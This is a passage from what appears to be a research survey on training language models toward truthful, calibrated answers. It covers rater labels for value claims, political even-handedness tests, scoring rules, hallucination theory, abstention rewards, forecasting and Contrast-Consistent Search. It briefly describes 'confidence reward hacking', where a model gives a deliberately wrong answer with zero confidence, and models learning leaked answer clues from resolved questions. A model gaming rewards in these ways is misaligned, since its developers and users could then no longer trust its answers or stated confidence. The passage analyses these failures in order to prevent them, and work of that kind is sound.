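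| Use the share of raters | 0.6 | Eating meat is wrong, with a confidence of 0.6. |
| Attribute the view | 1, for the statement that 60 of these 100 raters judged eating meat wrong | Many people think eating meat is wrong, and many do not. |
| State the premises | 1, for a conditional | If certain premises hold, eating meat is wrong. |

Forcing a choice by majority vote discards the minority's answers, so a 51 to 49 split produces the same label as a 99 to 1 split. If 60 of 100 raters chose one answer and 11 of them then switched, the model would learn the opposite answer. The policy makes most sense for a realist about values who trusts the raters to be right more often than not.

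A third label requires a rule for when to use it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed mathematics problems with political value claims. For the comparison methods that used correct labels, they marked the value claims "indeterminate" or gave them a target of 0.5. Methods without labels made predictions about as confident on these claims as on the mathematics. The value claims were easy to label because they came from a separate dataset, but in ordinary training data somebody has to sort them. "Torturing animals for fun is wrong" is also a value claim, and if every value claim gets the third label, the model learns to treat whether cruelty is wrong as an open question. If only divisive claims get it, the developer has to choose how much agreement makes a claim settled. A claim that people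 endorse 60–40 counts as settled if the cut-off is 55% and as disputed if it is 75%.

Labelling a claim with the share of raters who agree with it seems to avoid that choice and lose less information. With the usual logarithmic loss, a label of 0.6 trains the model to output 0.6, but "60% of people agree" and "60% likely to be true" are different claims.

A factual claim shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that 100 independent raters vote 60 to 40 that it is true, and that it seemed equally likely to be true or false beforehand. If each rater is right with probability 0.6, the vote multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

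(0.6 / 0.4)⁶⁰⁻⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,325,

so the claim is about 99.97% likely to be true. If the raters are guessing, it stays at 50%. If each is right with probability 0.4, it falls to about 0.03%. The share of raters is 0.6 in all three cases.

A moral realist could give a probability that "eating meat is wrong" is true, but would have to assume how reliable people are about morality. An error theorist would put the probability near zero, and Ayer would refuse to give one. No observation would check a probability of 0.6 for this claim, whereas people can check a 60% forecast of rain in Lisbon by looking at many days with the same forecast. They can also check an estimate of the share of people who agree with the claim by running another survey, though even a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A second survey would also show how much the estimate depends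 on who the raters were. A developer who wants that share should therefore train the model to predict "what share of this population would agree?" and present the output as the answer to that question.

Attribution replaces the moral claim with a claim about people, much as the Scientist AI proposal separates "S asserted X" from X. Realists, error theorists, expressivists and relativists would all give the new claim the same label. But the model then does not answer the original question. Someone who asks whether to give up meat learns only what other people think, and the developer still decides which opinions are too marginal to include.

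A conditional answer helps more with reasoning. An example is "If it is wrong to cause animals serious suffering for a minor benefit, and eating meat does so, then eating meat is wrong." A labeller can mark the whole sentence true by logic alone, and evidence about farm animals is relevant to the second premise. Expressivists can accept that label only if they can answer Geach's objection, since the sentence uses "wrong" inside an "if" clause. The developer has to choose the premises, and a model could always use premises that lead to the conclusion it is biased towards.

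Users can supply the value premises themselves. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports an audit of political answers in volunteers' own ChatGPT accounts around the 2026 US midterm elections. People named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked which Senate candidate they should have voted for. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers after the election, compared with 2 of 576 before it. Most of the 34 favoured Democrats. Stating a priority removes one value judgement from the question, but the answer still depends on a disputed prediction about which candidate's policies would make childcare cheaper.

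### Keeping disagreement as data

Some researchers keep each rater's answer instead of reducing the votes to a single label. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found a reason to do this even for questions that aren't moral. They asked people to judge, on a sliding scale, whether one sentence followed from another, and collected 50 judgements for each of about 500 pairs. Disagreement persisted as they collected more judgements and gave raters more context. For about a fifth of the pairs, two or more clusters fit the ratings better than one. Averaging the ratings for such a pair can produce an answer that hardly anybody gave.

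In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran trained a model to predict each rater's label separately while sharing most of its parameters across raters. On seven classification tasks, it did as well as or better than models trained on combined labels. Its uncertainty also tracked the raters' disagreements more closely. In the meat example, such a model would make 100 predictions, about 60 of them "true". After training, a developer could still combine these predictions, in different ways for different purposes.

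*Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, has developers choose explicitly whose judgments a model should follow. A developer specifies the composition of a jury, such as how many women or members of a minority group it contains, and the model predicts how such a jury would vote. When online content moderators specified juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. This shows how much the classifications depend on who judges, but the method cannot determine which jury is right. It also has to predict some raters' opinions from only a few of their labels.

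### Claims that mix fact and value

"The policy failed" can depend on a value judgement, even though it looks more factual than "eating meat is wrong". Suppose a city raises its minimum wage, and everyone accepts a study's finding that 40,000 workers got a pay rise and the city has 2,000 fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had. The policy succeeded if the aim was to raise low pay, but it broke the mayor's promise if the mayor had said no jobs would be lost. Whether it failed *overall* depends on how to weigh 2,000 jobs against 40,000 pay rises, which the study cannot determine. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume complained more generally that writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step.

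A labeller can separate such a claim into parts. "The city has 2,000 fewer jobs than it would have had" is factual but hard to verify, since nobody can observe the city without the wage rise. "The policy failed by the mayor's own standard" is also factual once someone has established what the mayor promised. Evans and colleagues recommend this approach for disputed questions, and it can shrink a disagreement considerably. The choice of standard remains, and it needs one of the five policies. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher quoted in The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, describes political questions similarly, saying, "You have to take the facts, and then you have to add your values".

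A labeller cannot always separate the factual part of a claim from the evaluative part. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), drew attention to "thick" concepts such as brutality and treachery, which both describe an action and evaluate it. Cruelty is another. Given the claim "Factory farming is cruel", a labeller can record how closely the animals are confined and how often they are injured, but deciding how much of this amounts to cruelty requires a moral view. John McDowell argued that someone who did not understand the point of condemning cruelty could not reliably apply the word to new cases. If he is right, the claim may have no purely factual part for the labeller to extract.

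### Political lean in truth-trained reward models

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by training only on uncontroversial facts. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models trained this way score political statements. They trained separate models on each of four sets of true and false statements: TruthfulQA, FEVER, the science questions in SciQ, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods generated by GPT-4 and Gemini. For each set, they used three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the training five times with different divisions of the data.

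They then gave the reward models 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written each pair, one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, with instructions to keep the style and length similar. The left-leaning statements received the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. Larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was especially strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and weakest or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

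Political examples in the training data do not explain the result. Fulay and colleagues found such examples in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and removed them before training. They also considered whether style could explain it. A reward model might penalise negations, for instance, if false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more of them. To test this, they trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the generated facts, so style may explain that case, but its results on the other three datasets were not clearly related to those of the larger models.

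The result does not show that left-leaning statements are truer, because most political statements contain a value judgement and the training data had no labels for those judgements. Fulay and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth, and that the political statements, which GPT-3.5 generated, may be biased. For example, GPT-3.5 may have written one side's statements in a more textbook-like style.

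Alternatively, the models may have picked up the association in pretraining. If encyclopedic prose and left-leaning opinions occur in similar contexts, training a model to reward the first could lead it to reward the second. Later evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Across ten models and 37 languages, texts from far-right and nationalist parties had higher perplexity than texts from social-democratic parties. The pattern was much the same before and after post-training, so Lerner and Yvon trace it to pretraining. However, a text can be improbable because its style or vocabulary is rare, and they did not study rewards for truth. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained models leaned right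 and moved left in post-training.

### Tests of political even-handedness

AI companies mostly measure how their models treat opposing sides, without trying to label either side true. They also have a commercial reason to look neutral, because a July 2025 executive order aims to keep "woke" AI out of the US government (Axios, *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025).

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, based on five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side where several legitimate views exist, and refusing without good reason.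 The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objected that OpenAI's talk of objectivity does not match what it measured. The five faults support this objection because they concern how an answer treats the user and the competing views, so an answer could avoid all five and still state a false unemployment figure. Applying the fourth also requires first judging which viewpoints are legitimate.

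Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. For one pair, a model might write a persuasive essay for a Democratic healthcare policy and another for a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. When GPT-5 graded the same responses, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85% of pairs. The two models may agree because they apply the grading instructions consistently, or because they have similar standards for balance.

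An even-handedness score would stay the same if "left" and "right" were swapped throughout the test. This is intended, but it means the score cannot be used to tell which side has the facts right. If one request in a pair asks for a defence of a false claim about vaccines, a model scores well by defending it as ably as the true claim. Anthropic separately asks Claude to be accurate and to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, which requires someone to decide where consensus exists.

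The choice of pairs matters too. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares the tone and helpfulness of a model's answers about matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or gun control and Second Amendment rights. A critic could object that the subjects in a pair deserve different treatment because their records differ. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses 3,240 new pairs, modelled on Anthropic's test, to train for even-handedness, so any judgement built into the pairs affects the model as well as its score.

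Newer models score higher. Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its 5.5 models in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result. In its own trial of only 36 pairs, it also found the two Claude models it tested even-handed on nearly all of them.

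In June 2026 the Washington Post asked chatbots directly about contested US policies and found much less balance. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. These figures do not contradict Anthropic's, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still take one side when asked a direct question.

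Answers can also vary with the user. In the first of the Princeton audits, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people put the same questions to ChatGPT with its memory of past conversations both on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect is small, but a test that uses only accounts with no history would miss it.

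Researchers outside the United States have to choose another reference point. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) compares about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 issues with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. Five of the models usually ended up near the midpoint of those parties, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. That midpoint is specific to Sweden, so a text on healthcare or gun ownership that counts as moderate there could count as left-leaning in the United States.

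## Calibration as a training target

Unlike the claim about eating meat, the forecast of rain in Lisbon will soon get a label that nearly everyone accepts. A developer can ask the model for a probability instead of a flat statement, compare it with the label, and train the model on the result. The same procedure works for a fact the model only half remembers, such as the date of Neptune's discovery.

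A model has good *calibration* if a fraction p of the claims it gives probability p turn out to be true. For example, if the model gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 30 of them.

### Scoring rules

Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, but training needs a score for each one. Let q be the probability the model reports and ℓ the label, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Two common scores are

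Brier score: (ℓ − q)²

Logarithmic score: −ℓ log q − (1 − ℓ) log(1 − q).

Lower is better for both the Brier loss and the log loss. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier loss in 1950 for weather forecasts. The log loss is the next-token loss applied to a choice between two outcomes. A model that outputs a probability of 0.9 has a Brier loss of 0.01 if the label is 1 and 0.81 if it is 0.

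Suppose the label will be 1 with probability p. The expected Brier loss is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's report, q, affects only the term (q − p)², which has its minimum, zero, when q = p. The rest of the expected loss, p(1 − p), comes from the uncertainty of the outcome. If the outcome's probability, p, is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, reporting 0.9 gives 0.25 and reporting 1 gives 0.30.

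A *proper scoring rule* gives the best expected score for reporting the actual probability. The logarithmic score is proper because, when the actual probability is p and the reported probability is q, the slope of its expected loss is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is zero only at q = p. Some natural-looking scores are not proper. If the loss is the distance between q and the label ℓ, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, the expected loss for p = 0.7 is 0.7 − 0.4q. This is smallest at q = 1, so training on that score would teach a model with a 70% belief to report certainty.

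A model usually has no access to p, but the same calculation applies to its own estimate. If it estimates 0.7 from the evidence, reporting 0.7 gives the best expected score by that estimate. This is close to what Bengio and colleagues mean by honesty in the Scientist AI proposal, where an honest report matches the probability supported by the evidence.

### The probability of a label

In this derivation, p is the probability that the label will be 1, which may differ from the probability that the claim is true. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines p over "correctness labels".

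Suppose a statement is false, but raters mark it "true" 80% of the time. If a model reports probability q that the statement is true, its expected Brier loss is 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q², or (q − 0.8)² + 0.16, so the best report is 0.8. A model that correctly reported 0 would have an expected loss of 0.8, five times the minimum. If a developer then checked the model's calibration against the same raters' labels, a report of 0.8 would look perfectly calibrated. Wrong reference answers have the same effect.

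More generally, suppose raters call a true statement true with probability a and a false one false with probability b. A model that believes a statement with probability p then does best to report

q = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, its reports range only from 0.8, when a claim is certainly false, to 0.9, when it is certainly true. A developer who knew a and b could convert these reports back into probabilities of truth. But, as before, learning a and b requires an anchor or an assumption about the raters.

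A proper scoring rule also cannot detect a true/false reversal. The Brier score stays the same if every label ℓ becomes 1 − ℓ and every probability q becomes 1 − q. Only the labelling determines which end of the model's scale means "true".

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the example of a forecaster who always states the annual average chance of rain.

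In a hypothetical city where it rains on 30% of days, one forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Another gives 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. The rainy days in the two groups make up 22.5% and 7.5% of all days, which adds up to 30%. Both forecasters are calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide when to carry an umbrella. The first has an average Brier loss of 0.21, and the second has 0.09.

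If half the statements in a test are labeled true, a model that answers "50%" to all of them is calibrated even if it can't tell which are true. Training on calibration alone would therefore not favor a model that can. Proper scoring rules avoid this, because they also reward probabilities that separate true statements from false ones. For a similar reason, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives most weight to a measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

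Calibration also depends on which claims are averaged together. A model that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about geography can still be calibrated across the two subjects combined.

### Why calibrated text models invent facts

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated language model must sometimes state falsehoods, even if its training text contains none. They use "calibrated" in a different sense here, which compares how often the model produces a piece of information with how often that information occurs in real text. The model need not state any probability.

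The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. The paper's example is that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Birthdays are also arbitrary in this sense. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern birthdays that appear there exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind would then concern birthdays that are not in the corpus. A model that matches the statistics of the text must therefore devote about 20% of its birthday statements to birthdays it has never seen. Almost all of these statements will be false, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and nothing in the corpus favours the right one.

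With some small correction terms left out, the bound is

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration.

The bound gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. It also depends on assumptions about how regular the unseen facts are. According to *Innovation* (2026), if one of these assumptions fails, the bound weakens as the corpus grows and eventually guarantees nothing.

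*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to questions and to models that can reply "I don't know". Any language model can be used to classify statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. On an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, the rate at which a calibrated model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements. A calibrated model that cannot distinguish real birthdays from invented ones will therefore generate many false birthdays.

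"Why Language Models Hallucinate" stresses that hallucinations are inevitable only for models trained purely to predict text. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer what it covers and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, since people do not write that way. So a developer who wants truthful answers has to give up calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense, but can still require that the probabilities a model states be accurate.

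### Tests that reward guessing

Models still make things up, even if post-training can teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute this to how tests are scored. Usually, a correct answer gets 1 point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" gets 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

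In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. A developer who picks models by accuracy would pick o4-mini.

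Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and state the scoring in the question: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2.) A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is above 0.75, so below that it does better to abstain.

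| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2026 paper tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The paper also tested a precaution in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but lowered ordinary accuracy, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the precaution raised every model's score at every penalty.

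Choosing the threshold is a value judgement. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift, so no single penalty suits every question. Stating the penalty means the model doesn't have to infer it, but someone still has to choose it. The rule also assumes that the reference answers are correct. If one is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses 3 points.

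### Rewards for abstaining

A developer can use the same kind of score in training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule above with a threshold of 50%. The paper compared this with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

The training method samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the model produces one invented answer and one "I don't know". Both score −1 under the two-way reward, so training favours neither. The three-way reward scores the abstention higher, so training makes it more likely. If the group also contains a correct answer, that answer scores highest, and training shifts the model towards answering.

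The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The two-way reward produced more correct answers than the three-way reward, but it nearly eliminated abstention. On questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while some other models answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

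Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should lead a model that maximizes its expected score to answer when it is more than 25%, 50% and 75% sure. As the reward rose, the share of abstentions increased from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and the share of wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. They recommend a reward of 0 because it gave the highest figure for correct minus wrong answers, but that measure counts abstentions as zero. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with the 0.5 reward would score highest, with 51.6 against 49.2 for the model trained with a reward of 0. The experiment therefore shows that the reward controls how cautious a model becomes, but it doesn't establish the right level of caution.

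A language model judged whether answers were correct by comparing them with reference answers. Two other judge models gave similar results, with wrong-answer rates of 18.2% and 20.2%. This agreement makes it less likely that the trained model had learned one judge's quirks, but all three judges used the same reference answers.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues had a model state a confidence q along with its answer, and combined a reward for correctness with a Brier penalty:

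R = ℓ − (q − ℓ)².

A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. The correctness term removes this incentive. If a model is right with probability p and reports confidence q = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be correct.

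The logarithmic score is proper but lacks this property. With the same correctness term, an answer that is 50% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking", shows that it can arise on practical datasets, and gives conditions under which a reward rules it out.

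Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each. The gap was 0.37 with an ordinary correctness reward and 0.03 with the combined reward, while accuracy stayed about the same (63.0% and 62.1%, respectively). On mathematics, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to reason about its uncertainty, without further training, reduced the gap on HotpotQA only to 0.34.

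The improvement is less impressive as a gain in knowledge. A model with 62.1% accuracy that always stated a confidence of 62.1% would be calibrated and have a Brier loss of 0.235. The trained model's loss was only slightly lower, at 0.21. It gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the reduction in the gap thus came from lowering the model's confidence overall, and a smaller part from giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

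Calibration also carried over imperfectly to other subjects. On six datasets that were not part of the training, the average gap was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 under the ordinary reward but still large enough to badly mislead a person relying on the stated confidence. On the HotpotQA questions, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly, and a right answer worded differently was labeled 0. The model therefore learned the probability of matching the reference text.

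The combined reward has a close connection with the threshold rule. Suppose a developer draws t at random between 0 and 1 and gives 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and nothing for an error, which creates the same incentives as the penalty t / (1 − t). A model that answers whenever its confidence q is above t will average

ℓq + (1 − q²)/2 = (1 + R)/2

points. Maximising R is therefore the same as doing well across all thresholds at once, when every threshold is equally likely. A developer who uses R need not choose one threshold, but implicitly gives the same weight to a setting where errors are nearly free and one where they are disastrous.

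Later work builds on both approaches. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) lets the user set a target accuracy in the prompt, such as 90%. The model then answers or abstains, aiming to be right on at least that share of the questions it answers. The paper reports that earlier attempts failed to make a single model distinguish between targets, and claims to be the first to succeed. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier penalty and adds the model's confidence in its reasoning to its confidence in the answer. Both methods still need a label for each answer.

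### Questions that events resolve

Forecasting questions get their labels from events. A developer asks the model for the probability that it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow, waits a day, reads the gauge and computes the Brier score. The label doesn't depend on a rater's opinion, and the model has no answer to copy when it makes the forecast. The model can also become more accurate than the people who train it, because they score it against what happened rather than what they expected.

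Developers can avoid much of the waiting by using questions whose outcomes are already known. They take a model whose training text ends at a certain date, ask it about later events, and let it search only for articles published before each question's forecast date. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, with the Brier score as the reward. The model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in accuracy and was better calibrated.

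However, past questions can give away their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) discusses several ways this happens. Suppose someone asked in 2024 whether a person would walk on Mars before 2040, and the question appears in a 2026 collection of resolved questions. It can only have resolved early because the answer was yes. A search engine can also return a page that somebody updated after the date it shows. A model rewarded on such questions learns to spot these clues to the answer.

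Slow outcomes, such as the sea level in 2100, are harder to deal with because they aren't known when the model is trained. A developer can train on questions that resolve within weeks and hope the skill carries over, but Damani and colleagues' results on unfamiliar datasets are a reason for caution. Another option is to test whether a model's long-range forecasts are logically consistent with one another, which can be done before any outcome is known.

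Many claims can't be checked against an outcome, such as claims about how many jobs a city would have had without its minimum-wage rise. A developer can instead ask a model whether the official unemployment rate will exceed 5% in December. The statistics office will publish the figure needed to label the answer, but that figure won't show whether the wage rise was responsible.

Questions that resolve quickly and clearly are therefore a biased sample of what people ask. Many are about elections, prices and sports results, and few are about causes. A model can be well calibrated on this sample and poorly calibrated on other questions, where a developer has no outcomes to check its answers against.

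### Who decides what happened

Even when an event happens in public, someone has to decide whether it fits the wording of the question. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have to do this before they can pay out.

In 2025, the prediction market Polymarket took bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. The market would resolve to "yes" if cameras recorded him in one, as judged by "a consensus of credible reporting". In late June he went to a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket with matching trousers and a collared shirt. Several news outlets called it a suit, but other people thought it was closer to the military-style clothes he had worn since the Russian invasion. Traders had by then exchanged more than $200 million on the question.

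Polymarket sends such disputes to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote, and those who commit more tokens get more votes. The voters decided on "no". Voters in the minority lose a small part of the tokens they committed, so each has a reason to vote as they expect the others to. A voter may also have bet on the result.

The voters in this dispute had to decide what "suit" meant. Nobody disagreed about what Zelenskyy wore that day, and the photographs were available to everyone. Defining "suit" or naming a newspaper as referee would have made a dispute less likely, but somebody has to do that before the event, without knowing which details will matter.

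If a developer used this market for training, the label would be 0. A model that classified the outfit as a suit and output 0.9 would have a Brier loss of 0.81, while one that predicted how the token holders would vote and output 0.1 would have a loss of 0.01.

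## Consistency checks as a training target

A *consistency check* tests whether a model's answers fit together logically. Unlike scoring a forecast, it doesn't require a label, such as a gauge reading or a vote about a suit, so a developer can run it on questions that nobody has answered. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846 and 0.5 that they did not. The two probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so a developer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing when Neptune was discovered.

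### Forecasts that guarantee a loss

Probability theory supplies many such checks. For any claims A and B:

- P(A) + P(not A) = 1
- P(A and B) ≤ P(A)
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

In 1926 Frank Ramsey pointed out that someone whose degrees of belief break these laws would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti developed the argument in the 1930s. Suppose a forecaster gives rain in Lisbon tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. The forecaster would then consider €0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, and €0.50 a fair price for one that pays €1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs the forecaster €1.10 and returns only €1. If the two probabilities add up to 0.9 instead, a trader can buy both tickets from the forecaster for €0.90 and collect €1. The sure loss is |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|, and training can use it as a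 penalty before anyone knows whether it rained.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Daniel Paleka and others, scores forecasting models by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, the trader can bet against both. These scores correlated with the models' Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known. The correlation helps developers compare forecasters before outcomes are known, but it is weaker support for training on consistency. Careful forecasters tend to be both consistent and accurate, but a model trained only for consistency could become consistent without becoming more accurate.

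For example, if a forecaster always gives rain a probability of 0.1 and no rain a probability of 0.9, no set of bets at those odds can guarantee the forecaster a loss. But in a city where it rains nearly every day, a forecaster who bets against rain at those odds will still lose money nearly every day.

The negation check also cannot detect a true/false reversal, because 0.1 and 0.9 add up to 1 in either order. Checks that use "and" can detect it if the developer knows which word means "and", because the reversal makes "and" behave like "or". For example, if P(A) is 0.6 and P(A and B) is 0.3, reversal turns them into 0.4 and 0.7, but a conjunction cannot be more probable than one of its parts. These checks still cannot detect a falsehood that is consistent with everything else the model believes.

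### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) applies the negation check to a model's internal vectors instead of its stated probabilities. The aim is to recover knowledge encoded in a model even when its output is false. The paper's method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), searches for a boundary between true and false statements like the one in the linear truth encodings, but without labels showing which statements are true.

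CCS starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". A program writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's internal vector for each version. The two vectors differ partly because the last words differ. To remove this difference, the program subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector.

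A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the vectors, then assigns each version a probability of being true. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe, and leaves the language model alone, to reduce the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term, confidence, requires one of the probabilities to be close to zero. Both terms are necessary because a probe could satisfy the confidence term alone by giving both versions a probability of zero.

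| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
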